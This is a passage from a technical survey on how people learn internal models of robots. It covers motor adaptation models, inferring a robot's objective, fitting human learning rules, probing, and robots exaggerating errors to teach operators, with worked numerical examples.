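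Both models can produce spontaneous recovery. In the context model, recovery occurs because people have spent most of the experiment with the first push, so during the channel reaches they come to think it probably applies again. To distinguish the models, Heald and colleagues reminded eight people of the first push on the third and fourth reaches of the channel phase. With Smith and colleagues' constants, the two-process model predicts that the expected force rises to about 0.46 after the reminders and drops to 0.27 within five more reaches, because most of the increase is in the fast part. The context model predicts a strong and lasting return, since people can tell from the reminders which context applies.

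The return was strong and lasted until the end of the experiment, more than 140 reaches later. The context model also fitted the data better overall than the two-process model, on a measure that penalizes extra parameters (the context model has seven and the two-process model has five). It fitted better for six of the eight people who received reminders and six of the eight who did not, though these groups were small.

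In a further experiment, Heald and colleagues tested whether people update a memory in proportion to how likely its context is. Twenty-four people moved a virtual bar and learned that the push went one way when they aimed one end of the bar at a target and the other way when they aimed the other end. They then made single reaches in which the end and the push either matched this pairing or did not, and the researchers measured how much one of the two memories changed. It changed most when both the end and the push belonged to that memory, least when both belonged to the other, and by an amount in between when they conflicted. Before the training, neither the end nor the push had a significant effect.

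The context model also changes how to interpret a measured learning rate. People learn faster when a disturbance tends to persist from one try to the next than when it keeps switching. In Heald and colleagues' simulations, this happens mainly because people expect the current context to continue when the disturbance persists, and so express more of what they have learned. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (2022) describes another explanation, in which the learning rate itself varies with experience. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) proposes a model that, like the context model, allows internal changes that don't show in behavior straight away, but it doesn't share the context model's probabilistic basis.

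For a robot, the difference matters most when a user returns. If the weak motor fails again after a repair, a user who recognizes the problem may need one or two tries instead of eleven. In the context model, an abrupt disturbance creates a new memory, while a gradual one alters an existing memory, so a motor that weakens over weeks might overwrite what the user knows about the healthy arm.

### Judging a robot's objective from its behavior

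People adapting to a push learn from errors they can feel. Someone who watches a robot car to find out what it values has to reason backward from its behavior to an objective that would produce it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, model this person as a Bayesian learner. The car's objective is a list of weights on features such as distance to other cars, acceleration and progress toward its goal. The person knows which features matter but not the weights, and holds a belief over candidate lists:

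new probability of a candidate ∝ old probability × how well the candidate explains the car's path

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. In *exact inference*, a candidate's probability drops to zero if any other path would have scored even slightly higher under it. Few people could make such fine judgments, so Huang and colleagues also consider approximate versions based on the distance between the path the car took and the best path under the candidate. One version keeps every candidate whose distance is below a tolerance and rules out the rest. Another multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(−λ × distance), where λ sets how strongly distance counts, so no candidate is ruled out entirely.

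Suppose three candidates are equally likely, and their best paths lie on average 0, 0.5 and 3 meters from the path the person saw. The tolerance is 1 meter, and λ is 1.

| Distance of the candidate's best path | Exact | With tolerance | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 m | 0% | 50% | 37% |
| 3 m | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Huang and colleagues also tried measuring the distance between the two paths by their difference in reward, and with a coarse measure that treats all paths with the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car, as identical. Together with physical distance, these measures gave five distinct approximate models.

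For each model, a computer chose traffic situations in which the car's behavior would lead a learner who fit that model toward the true objective. One situation was enough for the exact model, because every wrong candidate objective would have produced at least a slightly different path in it. The approximate models required more situations, up to eight.

Online participants watched the examples for one model and then saw six new situations. In each, they picked which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. Huang and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, leaving 161. Participants learned best from the examples for the model with physical distance and a fixed tolerance, and did significantly better than those who saw the examples for exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the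 other approximate models led to little improvement over exact inference. The best of the five models was chosen from the same data used in the comparison, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The number of examples barely correlated with performance, which makes it less likely that participants did poorly with the exact model just because they saw only one example.

In a harder follow-up test of the approximate model, a new group watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations, as they might if they rode along. People taught with the best model scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

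The errors suggested a reason. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. None of the models predicts this, because a Bayesian learner who sees the car merge in front when there is room can still expect it to drop back when there isn't. When Huang and colleagues added examples until people had seen every strategy, the best model's examples did outperform random ones, but only narrowly (p = 0.049, not corrected for the number of comparisons). Examples that covered every strategy but were otherwise random did not have a significant advantage.

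Huang and colleagues suggest that people may infer the car's objective and also learn its habits directly, or may first guess its strategy and then the details of its path. If either is true, a rule that updates only a belief about the objective leaves out part of how people learn from examples.

### When the robot is learning too

So far, the robot has stayed the same while the person learned about it. Suppose instead that the arm is learning to compensate for its weak motor, and its lag shrinks from 1 to 0 by 0.05 per try. The person starts with the correct estimate of 1 and corrects a fifth of the gap each time. The gap grows until each correction removes as much as the arm's learning adds:

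steady gap = change per try ÷ learning rate = 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25

By the twentieth try the arm no longer lags, but the person still expects a lag of about 0.25 and aims too far. If the arm stops changing then, the expected lag shrinks by a fifth with each further try.

A Bayesian learner who thinks the lag is constant falls further behind. With the same starting variance as before, they still expect a lag of 0.59 on the twentieth try, because they average recent observations with old ones that no longer apply. The threshold learner doesn't respond for the first five tries, since the gap doesn't reach 0.3 until the sixth. To remove the steady gap, a person would have to notice the trend and extrapolate it, so their internal model would need a second number for how fast the arm is improving.

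People seem to notice when a robot improves. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error, one to clean a room and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw early, middle and late clips of both. Their ratings of how much of the task the robot had learned rose from clip to clip. They rated the cleaning robot as ahead at first and behind later, which matched the robots' actual progress. However, participants knew they were watching robots learn, and the three clips were too far apart to show whether their estimates lagged behind the robot's progress.

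The participants formed beliefs about more than performance. Hilpert and colleagues sorted their comments and found ideas about the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. Comments that the robot lacked knowledge were common for the early clips and had nearly disappeared by the last. Some beliefs had no basis in the robot's programming. In an earlier round of nine interviews, for example, one inference was that the robot wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of its reward.

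People may also think a robot is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots and found that teachers judge learning mainly from visible behavior. Some of the robots followed a script and learned nothing, but their gaze and responsiveness made them seem to adapt. Teachers responded by exaggerating the movements in their demonstrations or adjusting their timing. For such a teacher, the steady gap is in the opposite direction, because the teacher expects progress that the robot hasn't made.

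In their review, Dallas and colleagues also argue that a robot may learn continuously while the teacher notices only once the robot's behavior has visibly changed. The teacher would then be a threshold learner, but they offer this as a possibility and don't measure where a threshold would lie.

### What a rule needs to match people

None of the four simple rules accounts for all of these findings. The table lists what a more realistic rule would have to reproduce.

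| What people do | Evidence | Rules that can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Retain learning that their current behavior doesn't show | Spontaneous recovery in Smith and colleagues' channel reaches | Two-process, context inference |
| Lose learning when there are no errors to maintain it | The slow fading of that recovery | Forgetting, two-process, context inference |
| Recall an old expectation after a brief reminder | The lasting return in Heald and colleagues' reminder group | Context inference |
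| Learn faster when conditions are consistent | Studies of disturbances that persist or switch | Context inference, or a learning rate that varies with experience |
| Treat similar paths as equally good evidence | Better teaching with a tolerance than with exact inference | Approximate inference with a tolerance |
| Assume that a robot always does what they have seen it do | Worse predictions after one-sided examples | None of the rules described here |
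| Expect a robot to learn if it looks responsive | Teachers' adjustments to scripted robots | None of the rules described here |

The evidence is strongest for memories that behavior doesn't reveal, since spontaneous recovery appeared in both motor experiments. The evidence for the tolerance is weaker because it comes from one comparison chosen after the fact. The list omits gradually shrinking steps, which many Bayesian models of people assume, because none of these experiments tested them directly.

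The first four rows also come from studies of forces on the hand, and people may learn differently about how readily a car yields. A designer can still use these rows to decide what to test. For example, if a robot will meet the same person again after a break, the designer can test whether the person picks up where they left off, has forgotten part of what they learned, or needs only a reminder.

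## Estimating a learning rule from behavior

In the motor experiments, researchers could use the channel to measure almost directly what people expected. No such measurement is available when someone steers a robot arm with gestures, so Tian and colleagues tried to infer both the learning rule and people's initial estimate using only recordings of where the arm was and what each person commanded.

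### Choosing the rule that best explains the record

For any candidate rule and starting estimate, one can calculate how probable the recorded actions are. Tian and colleagues look for the candidate that makes those actions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

In the lagging arm example, suppose a person points straight at the cup twice and then 1 unit past it twice. The table uses the earlier action model with β = 3 and a starting estimate of 0.

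| Learning rate | Estimate before each gesture | Probability of each recorded gesture | Probability of the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 | 95%, 86%, 30%, 48% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.50, 0.75, 0.88 | 95%, 50%, 82%, 90% | 35% |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 95%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 4% |

Of the four learning rates, 0.5 explains this record best. The starting estimate matters too. A person who began with an estimate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2 would produce the record 11% of the time, almost as often as one who began at 0 with the same rate.

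The general problem has the same form. Over all demonstrations and all steps, choose the learning rule and the starting θ to maximize

sum of log probability of (recorded action, given the physical state and the current θ)

where each θ follows from the learning rule, the starting θ and the history so far. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum without changing which candidate wins.

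Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, solved a simpler version of this problem, in which the person's internal model of the physics is wrong but never changes. They fitted the model to people's actions in tasks with known rewards. In a study with 12 people who played the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, the fitted model explained the players' actions better than the true physics did. When the internal model also changes, the number of unknowns grows with every step.

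### Making the problem solvable

The action model uses the value of each action to a person with internal model θ. That value depends on everything the person expects to happen afterwards, so calculating it means solving a planning problem from their point of view. Because θ changes at every step, each step requires solving a new problem. If 50 demonstrations lasted 100 steps each, one pass through the data would require 5,000 solutions, and fitting a neural network takes many passes. The noisily rational formula also divides by a total over all possible actions, which becomes an integral when commands can take any value. Finally, improving the rule by gradient steps requires calculating how the solution to each planning problem changes when θ changes slightly.

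Tian and colleagues avoid these difficulties by combining their linear formula for predicted motion with quadratic costs. In one dimension, let x be the arm's distance from the target and u the person's command:

next x = A × x + B × u

cost of a step = Q × x² + R × u²

Q is the weight on being off target, and R is the weight on effort. Setting A, Q and R to 1 leaves one free parameter, B, which is how strong the person believes the control is.

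With linear motion and quadratic costs, the total future cost of starting at x and acting as well as possible is always P × x² for some number P. This number has to agree with itself one step later, which gives the *Riccati equation*. Here it reduces to

P = 1 + P ÷ (1 + B² × P)

Its positive solution also gives the best command, which is −K × x, with the *gain*

K = B × P ÷ (1 + B² × P)

The action model then simplifies as well. The value of a command is quadratic in u, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve. The person's commands therefore scatter around −K × x, with

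variance = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 + B² × P))

Nobody has to compute the integral over all commands, because the total area under a bell curve is known.

| Believed strength B | P | Gain K | Standard deviation of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.618 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.781 | 0.55 |

Someone who thinks the control is half as strong pushes harder, though not twice as hard, because effort has a cost.

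The gradient comes from differentiating the Riccati equation. Since the equation holds both before and after a small change in B, the change in P must keep the two sides equal. At B = 1, this gives a slope of about −0.89 for P and −0.28 for the gain, so raising the believed strength by 0.1 lowers the gain by roughly 0.03. For matrices, Tian and colleagues use formulas from *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (East, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020), which derived them to train controllers that imitate an expert. *Automatic differentiation of Sylvester, Lyapunov, and algebraic Riccati equations* (2020) gives a simpler way to compute the same derivative, which requires solving only one additional linear equation.

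With this gradient, the learning rule can be almost any function that a computer can differentiate. Tian and colleagues use the transformer described earlier. At each step, a small network encodes the arm's position, the person's command and the arm's next position for the transformer, which predicts θ. The Riccati equation then turns this prediction into a bell curve of likely commands. If the recorded command was improbable, the chain rule gives the change in the network's weights that would make it more probable. The network also produces the starting estimate, so that does not have to be fitted separately.

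The shortcut limits which people the method can describe. A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent a driver who will pass either on the left or on the right but not in between. Tian and colleagues say that autonomous cars would need a method without the linear-quadratic assumption. They also assume that people plan with their current estimate as though it were settled, so a person who wiggles the arm just to see how it responds would look mistaken.

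### Tests on learners with a known rule

Nobody can check an inferred θ against a real person's expectations, so Tian and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people. They used the teleoperated arm and a version of Lunar Lander in which the person keeps the craft upright and must learn how strongly the engines tilt it. In each environment, they simulated the gradient learner and the threshold learner and collected 50 demonstrations for fitting. They randomized the starting positions and the motions the robot added to each command so that the data would cover many ways an internal model can change.

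The network was never given the true θ. Over 50 passes through the data, the likelihood of the recorded actions rose and the error in predicting θ fell, in both environments and for both kinds of learner. A robot that taught with the fitted rule did about as well as one that used the true rule.

The method's success with the threshold learner is evidence that it doesn't depend on smooth learning. But the simulated people had the kind of quadratic costs that the method assumes, and the method was given their goals. The tests therefore show that it can recover a learning rule when the action model is right, but not whether it can when the action model is wrong.

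### Pooling people and its price

A real person supplies much less information than a simulation. Suppose a robot needs to tell whether someone believes the strength is 1 or 0.5, and the arm is 1 unit from the target. The average commands of people with these two beliefs differ by only 0.16, while single commands vary by 0.44 to 0.55. After about 40 commands from the same position, the standard error of the average is about 0.08, half the difference. Even then, a robot that chose the belief whose predicted average was closer to the observed one would be wrong about one time in seven.

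The learning may not take that long. A person who starts at 0.5 and corrects a fifth of the remaining gap to 1 each time passes 0.9 after eight corrections. By the fortieth command, the person no longer holds the belief behind the first few commands.

The number forty depends on the invented costs and distance. From 2 units away, the commands that the two beliefs predict differ by twice as much while the scatter stays the same, so ten commands are enough. The two beliefs also predict different amounts of scatter, and a fit that uses this difference needs about half as many commands, if people's noise follows the formula. Even so, one person's commands will rarely show their whole learning curve.

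The usual remedy is to pool data from many people. If forty people all learn in the same way, one command from each at a given stage gives as much information as forty from one person whose learning has stopped. Tian and colleagues fitted their rule for the real arm to data from 12 people, who all learned to control it unassisted. They describe the result as an "average" model of human learning and note that individuals may learn differently.

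The average learner may not resemble any actual person. If half of the people correct 50% of the gap at each step and the other half correct 10%, the average is 30%, a rate that fits neither group.

| Corrections made | Fast person's error | Slow person's error | Average error | Share of the average error removed by the next correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |
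| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 10% |

Each person in this group learns at a constant rate, but the learning rate of the group's average curve falls over time, much as a Bayesian learner's does. A robot that planned with the average curve would predict an error of 0.31 after five corrections, when the fast learners have almost finished and the slow learners are less than halfway there. The transformer would have to learn from only 12 people how to recognize slow learners by their first few commands.

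In the simulations, the robot moved randomly, so the network's training data included people's reactions to unusual observations. The data for the real arm also lack these reactions, because the 12 real people saw only what the arm did in response to their own commands. If the robot later exaggerates the lag, it has to extrapolate from these data to predict how people will react.

### Mistaking a habit for a belief

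More data would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't remove others. For example, a cautious person might aim only half as far past the cup as they think necessary. Once they have fully learned that the lag is 1, they aim 0.5 past the cup. A robot whose action model doesn't account for caution infers that they expect a lag of 0.5 and have learned only half of the true lag.

Suppose the robot then exaggerates its lag until the person aims 1 unit past the cup. The person corrects for only half the lag they expect, so their estimate must have reached 2 by then. On the first try after the robot stops exaggerating, the arm lands on the cup, which surprises the person because they expected a lag of 2. They revise their estimate down, and after eleven tries with the true lag it is within 0.1 of the correct value. They are then aiming about half a unit past the cup again, so the robot has reason to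 resume exaggerating.

A flexible learning rule makes the mistake harder to notice. Let a be how far past the cup the person aims and L the lag they see. For a cautious person with a learning rate of 0.2 and no forgetting,

next a = 0.8 × a + 0.1 × L

Someone who acts fully on their estimate, but corrects only 10% of the gap and forgets 10% of the estimate at each step, obeys the same equation. If the two people start at 0 and their gestures are equally noisy, their gestures follow the same pattern whatever sequence of lags the robot shows them. To make either person aim at 1, the robot has to keep showing a lag of 2. The forgetful person then has a correct estimate, while the cautious person's estimate is double the correct value.

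Tian and colleagues describe this weakness. They expect that if a person has a specific bias, such as short-sightedness, the transformer will learn parameters that compensate for it, and they warn that the robot could then influence people in unintended ways. A fitted model can therefore predict behavior very well while misrepresenting what people believe.

The same confusion can arise without any bias if the robot is wrong about what people want. In the one-dimensional example, a person who believes the strength is 0.5 and gives effort a weight of 1 has a gain of 0.781. A person who knows that the strength is 1 but gives effort a weight of 0.36 has the same gain and the same scatter in their commands. If the second person tires and their weight rises to 1, their gain falls to 0.618, just as the first person's would if they learned the true strength. An observer who assumes that the weight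 is always 1 would therefore mistake the second person's fatigue for learning.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that many combinations of a reward and a way of planning fit the same behavior, and that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify the true one. For this reason, Reddy and colleagues fit internal models on tasks whose rewards they know. They found that when the rewards were unknown, the correct internal model was usually too difficult to learn.

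Even when the rewards are known, behavior may not identify a person's internal model. Reddy and colleagues point out that, with only one task, any action makes sense for a person who believes that every command leads straight to the target. They therefore combine several tasks and restrict the internal model to outcomes that are possible in the real world. Several tasks also help in the effort example. If the penalty for being off target is four times as large, the person who underestimates the strength uses a gain of 1.24, while the one who minds effort less uses 0.92. This works only if people adopt the new penalty as intended and their dislike of effort stays the same.

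### Probing

A robot can take *probing actions*, chosen so that people with different beliefs will respond differently, instead of waiting for informative behavior. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to goals in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. They call a situation a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things next. For each possible situation, their robot adds up how much the predicted actions differ across all pairs of goals. It looks a few moves ahead and weighs this total against progress on the task.

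The main test was a cooking task with 30 possible meals, in which a robot and a person take turns and only the person knows the recipe. In one example, the evidence so far fits both oatmeal and a parfait. The robot fetches a spoon, which both meals need, and leaves the person to fetch either salt or sugar. With simulated people, teams needed 0.7 more steps than the recipe required, on meals that took 18.7 steps on average. A robot that chose actions mainly to gain information needed 7.0 extra steps, because it often committed to ingredients that the meal didn't need. The trials with a real robot covered only two meals, and one of the researchers played the human partner.

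In the one-dimensional arm example, people's commands are more informative far from the target. At the target, everyone's average command is 0, whatever they believe the strength to be. At 4 units away, the average commands of people who believe the strength is 1 and people who believe it is 0.5 differ by 0.65, and a robot can learn as much from two or three commands as from forty at 1 unit. Probing can also help identify the learning rule. The gradient and threshold learners described earlier behave identically until an error falls below 0.3, so a robot has to show people small errors to distinguish the two.

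However, Ghose and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays fixed and that the robot already has a set of plausible policies for each goal. A person who is learning breaks the first assumption, because each probe also teaches the person something. To keep track of the person, the robot needs the learning rule, which may be what it is trying to find.

A probe also cannot separate explanations that predict the same response. People who underestimate the strength and people who mind effort less give the same commands at every distance, so no distance is a critical decision point between them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for an observer who sees a user's choices but not their outcomes. The user repeatedly picks among options with unknown chances of success and learns by Bayes' rule from the outcomes they perceive. A user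 who mistakes half of all successes for failures, choosing between options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, produces the same pattern of choices as an unbiased user choosing between options that succeed 40% and 20% of the time. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

Interventions helped identify confirmation bias, which can lead a user who expected a success to mistake a failure for one. When the observer made an option fail repeatedly, unbiased simulated users abandoned it while those with confirmation bias kept choosing it, so the observer could tell the two groups apart within 16 to 27 rounds. But Biechy and colleagues show that forced failures provide no information about the bias of a user who misses a fixed share of successes and always recognizes failures. They consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. They argue that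 nobody should use such methods outside low-stakes tests to which users have consented, and that nobody should ever fabricate outcomes.

A robot arm has more information than this observer because it can record what the person saw. It can also withhold an observation instead of falsifying one. Suppose the cautious person and the forgetful one both aim 0.5 past the cup, and the robot then hides where the arm stops for five tries. The cautious person still aims 0.5 past the cup because they have nothing new to learn from, while the forgetful one loses 10% of their estimate on each try and ends up aiming about 0.3 past it.

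Another option is to ask people, before they move the arm, to mark where they expect it to stop. From 1 unit away, both people command 0.78, but the one who underestimates the arm's strength expects it to move 0.39, while the one who minds effort less expects it to move 0.78. Their answers distinguish them without deception, though the question may draw attention to the arm's strength and speed up the learning it is meant to measure.

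## Speeding learning up

Once a robot has estimated how a person learns, it can choose actions that improve the accuracy of the person's internal model faster than practice alone would.

### Planning with the person in the state

In Tian and colleagues' planning problem, where the person's internal model is part of the state, the robot and the person share control. The arm carries out a blend of their commands:

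executed command = 0.5 × robot's command + 0.5 × person's command

The two commands determine the next state, so the probability of reaching a particular next state is the total probability, under the action model, of the human commands that lead to it.

When the robot's task is to teach, its reward at each step is

reward = −(person's internal model − true values)² − (executed command − person's command)²

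The first term penalizes the robot for as long as the person is wrong, and the second penalizes it for overriding the person. Neither term specifies how to teach, but the robot can change the person's internal model only through what the person observes, and a larger visible lag leads to a larger correction. The best plan may therefore involve *exaggeration*, which means making a real property of the robot look stronger than it is so that the person notices it sooner.

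Finding the best plan exactly would require computing the value of every state. The simulated arm's state has seven numbers, three for position and four for the internal model, so a table with 20 values for each number would need 1.28 billion entries. Receding-horizon control avoids the table by planning a few steps ahead, taking one step and planning again, but a short horizon can miss the later benefits of teaching.

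Tian and colleagues instead train the policy on a simulated person. The computer draws a command from the action model, blends it with the robot's command, updates the arm and the internal model, and records the reward. After many steps, an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization makes the more rewarding actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy changes at once. No real person has to practice during this training, but any inaccuracy in the simulated person carries over into the policy.

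### What exaggeration gains and costs

In the lagging arm example, the true lag is 1, the person's estimate starts at 0, and they correct a fifth of the gap on each try. Suppose the robot makes the arm lag by 2 for the first three tries and then returns it to its true lag.

| Observations | Estimate, unassisted | Lag the robot shows | Estimate with exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 2 | 0.400 |
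| 2 | 0.360 | 2 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 2 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 1 | 0.981 |
| 11 | 0.914 | 1 | 0.996 |

After three exaggerated tries, the person has almost learned the true lag, while an unassisted person is about halfway there. The robot then has to stop exaggerating, because a fourth such try would raise the person's estimate above the true lag, to 1.18, and more would move it toward 2.

The squared errors in the estimate after each of the first 11 observations add up to 1.76 without help and 0.44 with exaggeration, a reduction of 1.32. The robot added 1 unit of lag three times, so it used 3 units of squared exaggeration. The plan is worthwhile only if the penalty for each unit is less than about 0.44 (1.32 ÷ 3). This threshold matches the remaining error only by coincidence.

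The planning horizon matters here too, because a robot that looked only one step ahead would teach too little. A single exaggerated try lowers the next squared error from 0.64 to 0.36, a reduction of 0.28. It also makes every later error smaller, so it lowers the total squared error over 11 observations by 0.77.

A robot that chooses how much to exaggerate on each try can do better than this fixed plan. If squared exaggeration is penalized with a weight of 0.1, the best plan exaggerates the lag by about 1.58 times the person's remaining error. The arm then shows lags of 2.58, 1.76, 1.37 and 1.18 on the first four tries, and the exaggeration fades as the person learns. The total penalty for error and exaggeration is 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the fixed plan. Some exaggeration still helps when the weight is 1. The robot starts by showing a lag of 1.35, and the total penalty is 1.40 instead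 of 1.76.

The result changes if the reward penalizes the arm's distance from the cup instead of the error in the person's estimate. Exaggeration makes the first three misses 2, 1.6 and 1.28 units. Over 11 tries, the squared misses add up to 8.20, about three times the unassisted total of 2.76. A robot with this reward would do better to hide the lag if that took little effort, and the person would then never learn about it.

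But suppose the first three tries are practice and only the misses on the next eight count. The squared misses add up to 0.71 for an unassisted person and 0.002 for one who saw the exaggerated lag. This reward favors teaching even though it has no term for the person's beliefs, because a person with a better estimate performs better later.

### Amplifying a force on the leg

Emken and Reinkensmeyer (2004) tried a similar idea with walking nearly two decades before Tian and colleagues, in *Accelerating motor adaptation by influencing neural computations*. They had people step on a treadmill while a robot pushed on the swinging leg with a force that grew with the leg's speed. They turned this force on for 75 steps and then off for 75, four times. People adapted to it with an average time constant of 3.4 steps, so they corrected about a quarter of the remaining gap at each step.

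In a second condition, the robot strengthened the force for only the first step of each exposure. The time constant fell significantly, to 2 steps, meaning that people closed about 39% of the remaining gap with each step.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, write out a model of this kind of learning. After each step, the person adjusts the force from their muscles:

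next muscle force = f × muscle force − g × error

Here f is the share of the force that the person retains, and g is how strongly they respond to error. The leg behaves like a spring, so the error is the sum of the applied force and the opposing muscle force, divided by the leg's stiffness K.

In these equations, a constant push moves the muscle force toward a final level, and the fraction a = f − g ÷ K of the gap remains after each step. Amplifying the push by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − a) for one step would bring the muscle force to that level immediately. With a time constant of 3.4 steps, a is about 0.75, so the first push would have to be about four times its normal strength. In the arm example, a is 0.8, so the person would learn everything in a single try with a lag of 5.

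People don't follow the equations that closely. A later experiment in *Robot-enhanced motor learning* (Emken and Reinkensmeyer, 2005) fitted the learning model to each person separately and used it to set the amplification. On average, people learned to predict the force in about 26% less time, a significant gain but smaller than the model predicted. Emken and Reinkensmeyer think this was probably because people's learning parameters changed during the experiment. They also warn that people may not respond in proportion to larger errors, which would limit how far a robot can speed up learning. The simulated learner who almost ignored an error of 3 is an extreme case of this.

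Large errors can also be dangerous or discouraging, especially for people relearning to walk after an injury. Emken and colleagues therefore designed a robot to keep errors small during learning. They tested it with ten unimpaired people, using an upward push on the left leg as an artificial impairment. The robot minimized a weighted sum of squared step-height error and squared assistance force. This objective resembles the reward that counts misses, which favors helping the person but not exaggerating their errors.

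To keep the assistance from replacing learning, the robot's force had to fade faster than the person's, so in the model the robot retains a smaller share of its force from one step to the next than the person does. Emken and colleagues also had the robot ignore errors within the normal variation of a person's steps, so that its assistance could fade to zero even though the steps kept varying. Otherwise some assistance would always have remained, because the robot balances reducing error against limiting its force.

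### Teaching simulated operators

Tian and colleagues tested their teaching robot on the simulated gradient and threshold learners in the arm task and Lunar Lander. In the arm task, the simulated people had to reach a series of points along a path.

Tian and colleagues compared four robots:

| Robot | What it does |
|---|---|
| Active teaching | Plans with the fitted learning rule |
| Oracle | Plans with the simulated person's true learning rule |
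| No intervention | Lets the person learn alone |
| Random | Disturbs the person's commands at random |

The random robot also shows people motions that they wouldn't have produced on their own. If variety alone were enough, it would have taught them as well as the planning robot did. In both tasks and with both kinds of learner, active teaching corrected the person's internal model significantly faster than random disturbance or no intervention. It also did about as well as the oracle.

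In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped intervening once the learner's internal model was accurate enough, though nobody had programmed it to stop. The reward penalizes intervention, and intervening doesn't help a person whose model is already right. The exaggeration in the scalar example similarly faded as the person's error shrank.

The exception was the threshold learner in the arm task, with whom the robot had to keep intervening. The earlier threshold learner, who ignores errors below 0.3, shows why such a person is hard to teach. Without help, they stop learning at an estimate of 0.738. To restart their learning, the robot has to show a lag at least 0.3 above their estimate, or 1.038. They correct a fifth of that error, which raises their estimate by 0.06, so the next lag has to be 1.098. By the fourth such lesson, it has to be 1.218. The robot therefore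 has to exaggerate more as the person gets closer to the truth, which is the opposite of what works for the gradient learner.

The simulated learners were also unusually receptive. They treated the executed command as evidence about the arm, although half of it came from the robot, and adjusted their internal model to make that command look like a good choice. They could not suspect that the robot was interfering.

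### Teaching people to steer the arm

For the study with a real arm, Tian and colleagues fitted the learning rule to recordings of 12 people and tested the teaching robot with 10 others. All participants were between 18 and 34, came from the campus community and had a technical background. They steered the arm's hand by pointing with an index finger in front of a webcam. The hand moved parallel to a table, through four goals that formed a diamond.

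Software biased the arm in one of two directions, so that it behaved like a new robot. Each participant experienced one bias with teaching and the other without, because someone who had already learned a bias could not learn it afresh in the other condition. Tian and colleagues balanced the order across participants. Each condition had three demonstrations of about a minute each.

At first, the teaching robot took the arm further off course than the arm's bias alone would have. Later, people followed the diamond more closely than those at the same stage without teaching, who kept weaving around it. In a plotted example, the executed and human commands pointed in different directions early on and later aligned.

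Tian and colleagues could not observe the participants' internal models, so they measured the squared distance between each person's command and the optimal command given the arm's true physics. Commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The F statistic compares the variation that the teaching explains with the variation it leaves unexplained.

This result supports the claim that people sent better commands while the robot was teaching them, but it is weaker evidence that they learned faster. Faster learning should change how commands improve over time, but when Tian and colleagues split the interaction into halves, they found only marginal evidence that the effect of teaching differed between the halves (p = 0.098). They suggest that changes early in the interaction affected how people acted later.

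Participants didn't notice an improvement. Their survey answers showed no significant effect of teaching on how well they thought they performed (p = 0.689) or understood the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the interactions were too short for people to notice a difference. The exaggeration may also have contributed, since an arm seems harder to control when it has just veered further off course. With only ten participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference in their answers.

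The robot can also influence the measure indirectly. The measure uses the person's own command, not the robot's correction, but the robot affects where the arm is and what the person sees before each command. Someone who pushes back whenever the arm veers may send better commands without anticipating the bias. Researchers could distinguish this reaction from learning by turning the teaching off and recording how people control the arm on their own, but Tian and colleagues don't describe such a test.

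Even a lasting improvement could have more than one explanation. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, studied people who learned to reach straight while a force bent their movements. Models in which people learn which actions lead to which goals predict that their movements will bend the opposite way once the force is gone, mirroring their first attempts. Moullet and colleagues found that this mirror image was absent or much weaker than predicted. The results fit another explanation, that people behave as though they are aiming at shifted targets. An operator might likewise learn where to aim for each of the four points of a diamond and still do poorly with new points. Testing the operator on new goals, without the robot's help, would show how much of the learning applies to them.

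### When people blame the robot's help

Exaggeration gives a person misleading evidence to make their belief more accurate. A person who sees a lag of 2 learns quickly only because they take it as evidence of how the arm normally behaves. If they realize the robot is adding some of the lag, they have reason to discount what they see.

Suppose a person attributes all of the arm's real lag to its physics but only part of the lag the robot adds. The next table shows what happens over 11 observations if the robot again adds 1 unit of lag for the first three.

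| Share of the added lag that the person attributes to the arm | Estimate after three tries | Summed squared error | Highest worthwhile price per unit of squared exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.976 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
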